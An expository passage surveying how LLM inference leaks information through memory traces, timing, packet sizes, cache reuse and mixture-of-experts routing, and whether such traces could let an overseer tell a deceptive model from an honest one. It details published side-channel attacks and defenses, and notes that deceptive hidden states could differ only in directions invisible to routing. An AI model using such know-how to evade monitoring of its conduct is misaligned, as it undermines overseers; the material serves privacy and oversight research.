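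In another test they tried to recover the model's answers. They could tell only which group of rows the GPU had read from, out of 128 or 256 groups, and they were right about 99% of the time. They considered only the 3,000 most common tokens, which left roughly 23 or 12 candidates per group, respectively. A copy of the same model then picked the most likely candidate, which was the right token up to 88.9% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from the copy's ability to predict text.

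Text also leaks before it reaches the model. The tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, has many branches and looks up pieces of words in tables. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TDXRay, that recovered prompts with over 90% similarity from the memory accesses of a tokenizer running under Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine as an enclave protects a program. A standard method of hiding the lookups made the tokenizer about 19 times slower. Lee's group found a way to hide them that added no delay before the first token for prompts of ordinary length, though the prompt's length remains visible.

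In the capital city example, the memory addresses in the engineer's record would show which city the model named, so an engineer who knew the capital could pick out the false answer. Premise 1 is therefore false as stated. But the embedding lookup leaks only the text, which anyone who can read the model's answers already has. It does not show whether a false answer was a mistake or a lie.

### Shortcuts in software and hardware

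Whether a model's forward pass is data-oblivious can depend on the program that runs it. In a network that uses ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, so the weights that would multiply them have no effect on the result. Some programs save time by not reading those weights, which makes the memory addresses they read depend on the activations and therefore on the input text.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined one such program, PowerInfer, running under Intel TDX. In the models used, a typical neuron (one of the numbers in the middle of the feed-forward part) was nonzero for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens. The researchers observed only whether the program read the weights for each of 100 neurons in the first layer. They also had the model's weights, so they could test which words would produce the same pattern. They recovered prompts and answers with a BLEU score, which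 measures overlapping words and phrases, of more than 0.95 out of 1.

Activations are rarely exactly zero in models that use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as Llama-3.2-1B. To skip weights in those models, engineers have to switch the function to ReLU and retrain, or treat small activations as zero. The resulting model doesn't use all its weights for every token, so it no longer fits the definition of a dense transformer, even if its published description still calls it dense.

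Qu and colleagues found the same conflict between speed and privacy in training networks whose output layers have up to hundreds of thousands of neurons. Training is much faster if each input activates only a few neurons, but the choice of neurons reveals information about the input. Their system, TENNOR, hides the choice and runs 13 to 470 times as fast as a system that hides it with a general-purpose method. On one data set it cut the time from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. However, the reported version treats the positions of nonzero inputs as public, and the group does not claim that the whole program stays oblivious after compilation. TENNOR is for training on ordinary processors, not for running transformers, but it shows how much work it can take to make sparse computation data-oblivious, as dense multiplication already is.

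Hardware can also make running time depend on the data. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the running time of Intel's AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit built into some processors, depends on the values it multiplies. Some processors are also slower with subnormal numbers, which are too close to zero for the usual format to store at full precision. In both cases the program's operations and addresses stay the same, and only the time the operations take changes. Strictly, these are counterexamples to premise 2, as is power draw that depends on the values.

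Other variations don't break data-obliviousness. The software may use one kernel for a prompt of ten tokens and another for a prompt of a thousand, but the choice depends on the prompt's length, which is public. On a shared server, the public inputs must also include the lengths of the other requests in the batch.

Padding can hide a secret count as well as a secret length. For example, the number of moving objects in a video frame may reveal whether anyone is at home. Poddar's group adds dummy objects up to a fixed maximum and sends the GPU the same number of objects every frame, about twice the average. With this and its other protections, their system runs 2 to 6 times slower than an unprotected one.

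### Secret inputs and secret weights

So far the text has been the secret, and the model has stayed the same. But a person worried about deception may want to know whether the running model is honest or has been trained to deceive. In that case the weights are the secret, and to hide them the trace would have to be the same for all weights.

A program can be oblivious to the weights without being oblivious to the text, and vice versa. The embedding lookup is oblivious only to the weights, because the address of the row it reads depends on the text and not on the numbers in the row. If engineers permanently remove some of a model's weights and the program skips the gaps, the program is still oblivious to the text, because the gaps are in the same places for every text. But it is not oblivious to the weights, because two models with different gaps have different traces.

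Grover's group treated both the user's input and the model's weights as secret, and their tool tracked every branch that depended on either. Poddar and colleagues likewise assumed that the architecture was public and the weights were private. Both groups aimed for a trace that was the same for every model of a given architecture.

Now take two copies of Llama-3.2-1B and train one of them to deceive. Training changes the numbers in the weight matrices but not the size of the matrices. Both copies still need 262,668,288 multiply-adds to score the vocabulary, and they read their weights from the same positions. If they give the same answer to the same prompt, the embedding lookups match too. Let *w* be the full sequence of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and *θ* the weights. If no step takes a shortcut that depends on the weights or activations, then

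*T* = *f*(*w*)

with the same *f* for every *θ*. Given premise 2, it follows that

P(*θ* | *R*, *w*) = P(*θ* | *w*)

so the record says nothing about which model is running beyond what the text already shows. This repairs premise 1 by adding the text to the public information, and it is the argument from fixed-shape computation at its strongest. Even an observer who owns copies of both models can do no better than someone who only reads the prompts and answers. If the deceptive model lies only in rare situations and otherwise answers exactly as the honest one does, their traces will be identical the rest of the time.

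This follows from the definition, but only if the software meets the condition. If the program skips zeros, two models might produce the same words using different neurons, and their traces would then differ. Those traces would give an observer a rough picture of the activations, which might contain signs of deception that are missing from the text. Attention programs that sometimes skip rescaling also break the condition, though they reveal much less about the activations.

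The two models must also have the same architecture. LoRA, a common way to retrain a model, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a pair of small matrices alongside some of the existing ones. Unless engineers merge these matrices into the original weights, the program does extra multiplications that appear in the trace, so an observer could tell that someone had modified the model. A model trained to deceive and one trained to write better poetry could still have the same trace if their added matrices were the same size.

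## What the length and timing of generated text reveal

A dense transformer does almost the same work for every token it generates, but nothing fixes the number of tokens in advance. The program around the model is a loop that normally ends when the software picks the end token:

```
repeat
    scores = forward_pass(text)
    token = pick(scores)
    text = text + token
until token = END or the answer has N tokens
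```

The last line is a branch that depends on what the model has computed. The first rule of constant-time programming forbids such a branch if the computed values are secret. Two prompts of the same length can have very different traces, because one asks for the name of a capital city and leads to 5 passes, while the other asks for the city's history and leads to 800. Let *n* be the length of the prompt and *m* the length of the answer. Apart from the embedding lookups and the shortcuts in some software, the trace is

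*T* = *f*(*n*, *m*)

so the whole program is data-oblivious only if the length of the answer is public.

Cryptographers would solve this the way they solved the power calculation, by always doing the maximum amount of work. The program would run *N* passes for every prompt and discard any output after the end token. If *N* is 4,096, an answer of 300 tokens would take almost 14 times as many passes as it needs.

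### How much a length can reveal

Suppose an observer learns only *m*, a whole number from 1 to *N*. Let *S* be any secret, such as the topic, the language or whether the answer is a lie. Then

*I*(*S*; *m*) ≤ *H*(*m*) ≤ log<sub>2</sub> *N*

The length can reveal no more about *S* than the uncertainty in the length itself, which is greatest when all *N* lengths are equally likely. For *N* = 4,096, the length of one answer reveals at most 12 bits, while the text of 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 could carry nearly 70,000 bits.

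This limit matters for recovering the text but not for answering a yes-or-no question, which takes only one bit. Whether the length supplies that bit depends on how closely it is related to the answer, which researchers have to measure case by case. The limit applies to each response separately, so fifty responses could reveal up to 600 bits.

The observer can estimate the number of tokens from the total generation time, since each pass takes about the same time. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) found a correlation of at least 0.987 between token count and generation time for four open models on their own machine. For GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet, the correlation was only 0.370. They suspected that network delays, other users' requests and speed-up methods had weakened it.

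Zhang and colleagues used response times to find out which language a model was translating into. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, because tokenizers split some languages into smaller pieces. An observer of encrypted traffic can also see how many bytes go in and come out. Zhang and colleagues first recorded these quantities for 1,000 sentences in each language, then tried to identify the language of new requests. For a model called Tower, exact token counts gave an average precision of 48% from one request and 82.5% from fifty. Response times measured between Ohio and Oregon worked just as well, giving 83.2% from fifty requests. For two other models the figures were 75.8% and 81.3%. There were nine to twelve possible languages. Chinese and Russian were always identified correctly, while Portuguese was identified correctly only 34% of the time on one model.

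In another experiment, models sorted texts into two classes and explained each decision. One task was to decide whether two arguments took similar positions, and Gemma2-9B, an open model, wrote longer explanations when it decided that they did not. Over twelve such tasks, an observer could infer the decision from the length of the output 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompts contained sample explanations of equal length for both classes. When the samples instead exaggerated the model's tendency to write more for one class, the success rate rose by about 15% on average. With such samples, an observer could infer 74.7% of GPT-4o's decisions over the internet from timing alone.

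The group also repeated the analysis using only the texts the model had classified correctly. The success rate rose by about 1%, which they considered too little to suggest that length was a better clue to the class the model had named when the model was right.

An observer who detects a refusal learns something about the model's own conduct. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports that a program on one GPU can detect refusals by a model on another GPU, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. The program times its own reads from the server's main memory, which slow down while the other GPU is writing there. The slowdown shows how long the model spends generating an answer, and the answer lengths estimated from it had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the real ones.

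The program identifies a refusal only by its short duration, so it fails on models that respond to forbidden requests at full length, and it would presumably mistake a short helpful answer for a refusal. It also needs a model that keeps writing data to main memory while it generates. A widely used type of server that writes in bursts leaked too little to measure, and even in favorable setups the full method worked in only about two thirds of new runs.

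### Packet sizes and gaps

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece, so that the user can start reading before it is complete. Encryption hides the content of each packet but not its size. With TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic,

size of encrypted data = size of original data + *C*

where *C* is a constant. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a packet of 95 bytes carried the token "Port" and one of 93 bytes carried "ug". The extra data came to 91 bytes each time, so anyone who knew this could work out the number of letters in every token.

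A series of token lengths can reveal far more than a single total. If a token can have any of 16 lengths, its packet size reveals up to 4 bits, so a 500-token answer reveals up to 2,000 bits. The true figure is lower because short tokens are more common and words follow one another in predictable ways. But packet sizes can distinguish answers with the same number of tokens. For example, if the capital in the engineer's example is Canberra and the false answer is Sydney, the correct name is two letters longer.

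Researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained language models to guess an answer from its token lengths. According to Cloudflare, they reported that under ideal conditions they could reconstruct 29% of answers and infer the topic of 55%. Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples, but accuracy varied enormously with other prompts and models. The engineers add that an observer cannot check which guesses are right.

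The gaps between packets also carry information. *NetEcho* (2025), which studies how to recover conversations from encrypted traffic, notes that tokens usually leave the model at steady intervals. An observer can use this to estimate how many tokens a larger packet contains. Speculative decoding, a speed-up method that sometimes produces several tokens at once, makes the intervals less steady and more informative.

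McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, studied whether packet sizes and the gaps between packets reveal the topic of a conversation. They took 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers on the traffic from 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

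They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a classifier catches most of the conversations on the topic and rarely flags others. They put random guessing at 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and no lower than 71.2% for the rest. Packet sizes usually provided most of the signal. For Mistral Large, the best score was 100.0% using packet sizes alone and 64.3% using only the gaps between packets.

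In practice, few people ask about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or projected how well an observer would do if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that the observer could catch up to 20% of these conversations without any false alarms. However, 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to measure such a low rate of false alarms. If the classifier caught 20% of the real conversations but wrongly flagged just one unrelated conversation in 10,000, only one flag in six would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the figures are projections and advise caution. They also tested only one topic, and answers to 100 versions of the same question are likely to resemble one another.

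Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of requests in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories: summarization, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They ran ten open models on their own server and sent each prompt to each model 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. For each model, they trained a classifier on 48 prompts and tested it on the remaining 12.

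Using only the traffic from the model to the user, the classifiers identified the right category 67.37% of the time, compared with 16.67% for guessing. Accuracy was 55.40% using timing, 49.11% using packet sizes, and 37.12% using the total response size and number of packets, so the timing and sizes of individual packets each revealed more than the length of the response. The classifiers most often confused code with mathematics, perhaps because answers in both categories have many similar steps.

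Pouryousef and colleagues could also tell which of the ten models had written an answer, with 95.67% accuracy compared with 10% for guessing. (Their abstract gives higher figures than their detailed results, 97.7% for the model and 76.7% for the category.) Two of the models shared an architecture, and one had extra training in science. The classifier recognized 100% of the answers from one of these two models and 96.7% from the other.

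This is consistent with the result that two models with the same architecture have the same trace, because that result compares models that write the same text. These two wrote different answers, and the packets reflected the differences. Some of the signal may not have come from the text. The smallest burst of packets in a response hardly varied for a given model, which the group thinks could be due to how the serving software streams or ends a response.

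An observer might likewise distinguish a model trained to deceive from the original, but other kinds of training could also change the packets. The method requires labeled examples from every model under consideration. It is also sensitive to changes in the prompts, and adding instructions around them reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

### Prompts that share a cache

The time before the first token can reveal something about earlier requests. Many prompts begin the same way, for instance with the same long instructions. A server can save the KV cache for such a beginning and reuse it, which gives exactly the same results because each token attends only to the tokens before it. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) puts the saving at the difference between hundreds of milliseconds and tens. If *c* is the number of prompt tokens already in the cache, the trace becomes

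*T* = *f*(*n*, *m*, *c*)

If the first 4,750 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt are in the cache, prefill processes only the remaining 250. If all users share the cache, a fast response to one person's prompt suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts made of random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent, and compared response times with and without an earlier prompt that began the same way. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all users. After they notified the providers, at least five made changes.

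Gu and colleagues also used the timings to infer that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, processes text strictly from left to right, a detail OpenAI had not published. The timings showed that the model reused its cache for texts with the same beginning, which is impossible if tokens also attend to later ones.

Guessing another user's prompt is much harder than detecting that it matches a known one. Gu's group could not do it in practice because they were unable to reliably detect one additional cached token, and because checking a guess puts that guess in the cache. Other researchers have had more success in controlled settings or with prompts that follow a known template. *Governing the KV Cache* cites an attack that recovered the name of a disease from such a template 62% of the time, but descriptions of symptoms only 13.5% of the time.

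Timing results from a quiet server may not carry over to a busy one. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested this on a server with real users. With only their traffic, a randomly chosen uncached request took longer than a randomly chosen cached one 65.0% of the time. When artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, this fell to 53.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

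The simplest protection is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve most of the benefit, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes another defense, points out that separate caches prevent reuse between users, which is the purpose of a shared cache. A server can also delay its fast responses. Hiding the difference completely would require making them as slow as the slowest uncached responses, so users would no longer benefit from the cache. Random delays slow responses less but leave some of the difference visible.

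Cache timing has little to do with what a model intends. The value of *c* depends on what people sent earlier, and the server determines it before the model processes the new part of the prompt.

### Padding, batching and extra packets

Providers can disguise the packets of an answer by adding random characters to each one, sending several tokens together, or inserting fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

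| Defense | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger pieces |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better for most other models in the test. But some providers already grouped tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages, and still leaked information. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and scored at least 99.0%.

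Cloudflare adopted random padding in 2024 for its own models and for traffic customers send through it to other providers. After McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined, and others never replied. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* says padding is on by default but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth.

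Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's announcement of the research, judges that with its padding the attack is no longer a practical risk, although a score of 92.9% still sounds high. The projections for rare topics make this judgment plausible. In the main experiment, Microsoft's version of GPT-4o-mini scored 93.4% without padding, and an observer trying to catch one in ten of the rare conversations would have been right only 2.3% of the time when flagging one. McDonald and Bar Or warn that better classifiers could change the assessment.

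Random padding hides the length of each token but not the number of packets or the gaps between them. To hide those too, a provider would have to send equal-sized packets at a constant rate for the same length of time after every prompt. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that constant-rate defenses developed for web traffic more than double bandwidth use, and argues that systems that prioritize efficiency cannot eliminate leakage.

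Equalizing only the number of tokens can add less overhead when answers have similar lengths. Zhang and colleagues estimated that extending every translation to the longest expected length would add an average of 13% to the running time for two models and 93% for Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. They also asked models for explanations of exactly 60 words. On three tasks that leaked heavily, this reduced the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but made almost no difference for Gemma2-9B.

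### Whether length could reveal a lie

None of these studies compared lies with honest answers or mistakes. Researchers used length, timing and packet sizes to recover a topic, a type of task, a language, a classification, a refusal, the identity of a model or part of an earlier prompt. The "adversarial requests" in the traffic benchmark are also a category of user request. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that a secret in a model's prompt can affect the length and style of harmless replies. However, they recovered the secret by reading the replies, and it was a fact the model had been given, not an aim.

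A model's lies could still differ in length from its honest answers. Suppose lies average 120 tokens and honest answers 100, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, and they are equally common. An observer who calls every answer over 110 tokens a lie would be right about 63% of the time. But if only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the same rule would flag about 585 honest answers for every lie it catches. It would also flag answers that are long because the request called for it, whatever the model's aim.

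An overseer who can read the answers gains little from also measuring their length and timing. The text already determines the number of passes and the size of each token. In a dense model that generates one token per pass, the gaps between tokens mostly reflect the speed of the server and the network.

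## Mixture-of-experts models and their routing

A dense transformer uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers with many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small part of each such layer, called the router, chooses a few of them to run for each token. Engineers can therefore make a model much larger without greatly increasing the computation per token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites models that use only 2% to 15% of their parameters for each input. Many recent large models have this design, and premise 1 is false for them even if we ignore the embedding lookup.

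### Top-k routing

The router is a matrix *P* with one row for each expert. The program multiplies it by the token's hidden state *h*, which gives each expert a score:

*g* = *Ph*

It then keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores. If *S* is the set of chosen experts, the output is

*y* = Σ<sub>*e* ∈ *S*</sub> *a*<sub>*e*</sub> FFN<sub>*e*</sub>(*h*)

where FFN<sub>*e*</sub>(*h*) is the output of expert *e* and *a*<sub>*e*</sub> is its weight, usually computed from the scores with softmax. Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and *k* is 2. The program runs experts 1 and 3 and, if it applies softmax to those two scores, gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a different text raised the second score from 0.5 to 1.1, the program would run experts 1 and 2 instead.

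The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and routes each token to 4 experts per layer. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes a model with 896 experts per layer, 16 of which run for each token, plus two shared experts that always run.

A simple program for one layer of gpt-oss-20b might look like this:

```
for e = 0 to 31:
    if e is in S:
        y = y + a[e] × expert(e, h)
```

The `if` branches on the hidden state, and the memory addresses also depend on the hidden state because each expert's weights are stored in a different place. The address in the embedding lookup depends only on the token, whereas the hidden state also reflects the context and whatever else the model has computed so far.

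The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, because every token uses four experts of the same size in every layer. An observer who can only count multiplications therefore learns nothing from a single token's routing.

A program could hide the choice by running every expert and multiplying the unwanted outputs by zero. That would take 8 times as much expert computation for gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts, and 56 times as much for the model with 896, which defeats the purpose of the design. If the observer sees only how many tokens each expert receives, padding those counts can add less overhead. *CipherGenome* (2026) tested this on an MoE model for DNA. From the token counts alone, a classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 54.9% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. Padding that revealed only one number per layer reduced this to 8.9% and increased the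 number of slots sent by 38%. Padding that removed the leak completely required 2.71 times as many slots as no padding.

In another design, expert-choice routing, each expert picks the same fixed number of tokens from the batch, so its workload reveals nothing about them. But one user's tokens can displace another's. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this displacement to recover 996 of 1,000 secret words from the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model they modified to route this way. They assumed an attacker who had a copy of the model and could control which requests shared a batch, and they limited the guesses to lowercase letters and spaces.

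### How much text the choices contain

In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, there are

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

ways to choose 4 experts out of 32. Identifying one of them takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(35,960), or about 15.1 bits, so the choices in all 24 layers contain at most

24 × log<sub>2</sub>(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token.

This calculation comes from *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026). The total would reach 363 bits only if every set of experts were equally likely and the layers were independent. Nuriyev and Kulp measured how often each set occurred in each layer, calculated the entropies and added them up to get 206 bits. That figure is still an upper limit, because the selections in different layers are often related, and adding their entropies counts the shared information more than once.

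The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17.6 bits. The 206-bit estimate is almost 12 times as large. At most 17.6 of those bits can be about which token it was, and the rest may reflect the context, since the same token can go to different experts in different sentences. The comparison shows only that the routing choices could carry enough information to identify the token, and other information as well.

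To test whether the selected experts identify a token, Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, split into sequences of 32. For each token, they recorded which four experts ran in every layer, but not the experts' scores or order. They then trained other networks to recover the text from these records and tested them on 10 million new tokens. A network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1% of tokens. A transformer that processed all 32 positions together recovered 91.2%, and the right token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time. Some of the improvement probably arises because words in a sentence help predict one another.

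The recorded choices came from the software itself, so these figures apply to an observer with a complete and accurate trace. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the choices with random ones, accuracy fell, but they could still recover some of the text. They did not measure accuracy with fewer layers, study long texts systematically or try the same decoder on another model.

### What the hardware exposes

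*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how much of this information an observer can get from the hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model that has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and runs 6 experts per layer for each token.

What an observer can learn depends on the phase. During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. An observer can at best learn how many tokens each expert processed, which Ding and colleagues call the expert load. If the first token goes to experts 2 and 5 and the second to experts 2 and 7, expert 2 has a load of 2 and experts 5 and 7 each have a load of 1. Swapping the two tokens would not change these loads. During decode, each pass processes only one token, so the observer can try to identify the exact set of experts that token used.

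On an ordinary processor, the time each expert took was proportional to its load, and another program on the same core could estimate that time. On an NVIDIA GPU, the number of threads used in one step of each expert matched the load perfectly. The group also identified which experts ran during decode on the GPU, with a 3.4% error rate. *GATEBLEED* (2025) reports a similar result for a small model with two experts of unequal depth.

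Ding and colleagues also checked whether the routing choices were related to a prompt's subject. The loads of 353 of the 1,664 experts differed significantly between 100 prompts about the common cold and 100 about hemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, 85 experts had significantly different loads. The significance threshold was strict enough that chance alone would rarely produce even one such difference. The choices were also related to the output token. They differed significantly between "I" and ";" for 333 experts, and between the digits 1 and 2 for 87.

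The group reports a 99.8% success rate in inferring private details from health records and 92.8% in reconstructing the model's answers. The health records were synthetic, and the classifier for illnesses chose from a list of 116. The observer also needed access to the same processor core or to the GPU's performance counters, and had to train on known prompts first. The results show that hardware can expose routing, but not how often an outsider could observe it on a commercial server.

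If a model runs on several GPUs, an observer can also examine the network traffic between them. Engineers often put different experts on different GPUs, and the software sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts selected for it. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains that the destinations and amounts of data depend on the router's choices.

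*INC-MoE* (2026) instead sends every token to every GPU. With 64 experts spread over four GPUs and 8 chosen per token, each token would already have to go to 2.74 of the three other GPUs on average, assuming all experts are equally likely to be chosen. Sending it to all three adds about 9% more data. The method is meant to increase speed, but it also hides the routing from someone who sees only the traffic between GPUs. Each GPU's work still depends on the routing.

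### Running experts separately or together

The same model can expose more or less of its routing depending on the software that runs it. Hugging Face's *Experts backends*, a documentation page for a popular library, explains that the library's methods of running experts all perform the same high-level computation but carry out the matrix multiplications differently. A user can switch methods while the model is loaded.

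The most direct way to run the chosen experts, often called eager execution, is to launch separate work for each one. The experiment in *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which inferred an AI agent's approval rule from GPU timing, used this method. A fused program instead combines the chosen experts into a fixed sequence of kernels. Fu and colleagues profiled the fused MoE kernels in vLLM, which is software for serving language models, and all 360 decode steps they recorded launched the same sequence of 216 kernels.

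An observer who saw only this sequence would learn nothing about which experts ran in those steps. But Fu and colleagues point out that they profiled decode, while their timing experiment observed prefill, so the profile does not show that fused kernels would have prevented the attack. The sequence is also easier to keep fixed during decode, because with a single token, even a program that runs experts separately launches exactly *k* of them in each layer. During prefill, the number it launches depends on how many different experts the prompt's tokens chose.

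Identical launches also don't prove that the GPU did the same work. A launch specifies the kernel and the number of threads, but the kernel can then read the router's choices from memory and use them to decide which weights to fetch. *RaMP* (2026) describes a kernel whose launch looks the same each time, although it contains several versions of the same multiplication. Its threads read from memory which version to run, and any threads that aren't needed stop immediately.

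The number of launches can also change while memory traffic stays the same. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) combines a whole decode step into one launch. Splitting the step the usual way added 111 to 239 launches per token, but these read almost none of the model's weights, and both methods read the same number of bytes.

Suppose gpt-oss-20b processes two tokens together. If the router selects the same four experts for both tokens in a layer, the program needs the weights of four experts, but if the tokens share no experts, it needs twice as many bytes for eight. A fused kernel can handle both cases with the same launch. Whether the amount of data read differs between them depends on the program. According to *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, loads each selected expert once per tile of work on NVIDIA GPUs when it processes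 9 to 128 tokens together. On Apple's GPUs, it processes each token's experts separately if there are fewer than 32 rows of work, so two tokens that share an expert may cause it to request the same weights twice.

| What the observer sees | One token at a time | Several tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| Expert launches, if experts run separately | Always *k* per layer | Depends on how many different experts the tokens chose |
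| Expert launches, if the program uses a fixed fused sequence | Always the same | Always the same |
| Bytes of expert weights requested | Always the same | Depends on the routing if the program loads each chosen expert once |
| Addresses of expert weights | Depends on the routing | Depends on the routing |

A fused kernel's running time can depend on the routing too. *MoRE* (2026) found that one such kernel looped through every expert number from the lowest to the highest used by a block of work. For a block that used experts 3 and 5, the loop covered three numbers, and for one that used experts 3 and 30, it covered 28. The extra steps made the kernel slow, so the researchers changed it to go directly from one chosen expert to the next.

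### Two models that write the same text

An honest and a deceptive dense model with the same architecture have the same trace whenever they process and write the same text, unless the software takes shortcuts. This is not true of MoE models. The router's choices depend on hidden states, which depend on the weights *θ* as well as the text *w*, so

*T* = *f*(*w*, *θ*)

and the two models may use different experts to write the same words. If an observer already has the text and an exact copy of the model, however, the record adds nothing, because the observer can run the copy and find out which experts it uses. The only exceptions are small rounding differences that occasionally change a choice. The trace can be informative when the observer does not know exactly which model is running, or has no access to its activations.

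A privacy experiment shows that routing can contain information about a model's training that is hard to get from its output. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether a given text had been used to fine-tune a model. They started with a classifier that combined many measures based on the model's token probabilities, then added the average probability with which the router chose each expert.

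Tan and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of text, and adding the routing data helped the classifier in all nine cases. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of training texts it caught rose by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For OLMoE-1B-7B on scientific papers, it rose from 86.9% to 95.3%. When they repeated this test with the router's weights frozen during fine-tuning, the gain was still 9.0 points, so the change must have come from the hidden states that the router received. The routing data came from the software and included probabilities that a hardware observer would not see, but some of the benefit remained when they used only the list of chosen experts.

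Routing could therefore, in principle, distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one that writes the same text. Whether it does in practice depends on what the router responds to.

### What the choice of expert means

There is some evidence that each expert handles a subject, as the name suggests. Developers of several open models have reported that their models use noticeably different experts for texts from different fields. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found clear specializations among very simple experts and reports that causal tests confirm them. In that model, changing a word's meaning through context could change 86% of the experts that processed it. *RouteScan* (2026) uses the thread counts of individual experts to audit models for harmful behavior.

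*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found weaker evidence that routing depends on a prompt's risk. Mixtral's routing differed only modestly between benign and harmful prompts and involved experts throughout the model. These results are averages over ten prompts, and Mixtral may be a poor example because its developers found that its experts specialize little by subject.

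Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing reflects the geometry of the hidden states and need not follow subjects that a person would recognize. The router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so for any two hidden states *h* and *h*′,

‖*Ph* − *Ph*′‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ × ‖*h* − *h*′‖

where ‖*P*‖ is the most by which the router can stretch a difference. If two hidden states are close together, their scores must be close too, and the program will usually choose similar experts. But hidden states that are far apart can also lead to the same experts. In the model with 896 experts, the router turns a hidden state of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores. A hidden state can therefore change in at least 6,272 independent directions without affecting any score in that layer. If honest and deceptive hidden states differed only in those directions,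 the layer's routing would be identical. Even a difference that does affect the scores shows up in the choice of experts only if it changes which ones rank in the top *k*.

Wang's group also found that routing often doesn't match human judgments of similarity. They took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three MoE models. Two solutions to the same question written by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as two solutions to different questions written by the same model. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts during prefill, but the routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. An observer who recorded only prefill could miss such differences.

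This is consistent with the results on illnesses from Ding's group, because Wang and colleagues agree that large collections of text from different fields tend to use different experts. They object to reading a precise meaning into the routing of a particular text.

Lasy and colleagues take a position in between. They used a separate network to break hidden states down into features that a person can describe, found the 20 features that best predicted when the model would use each expert, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert handled a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average. An expert seems to handle many unrelated things, though not an arbitrary collection.

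This may explain how Nuriyev and Kulp could recover so much text even though individual experts are hard to interpret. The combination of 96 expert choices across 24 layers narrows the possibilities far more than knowing that one expert ran.

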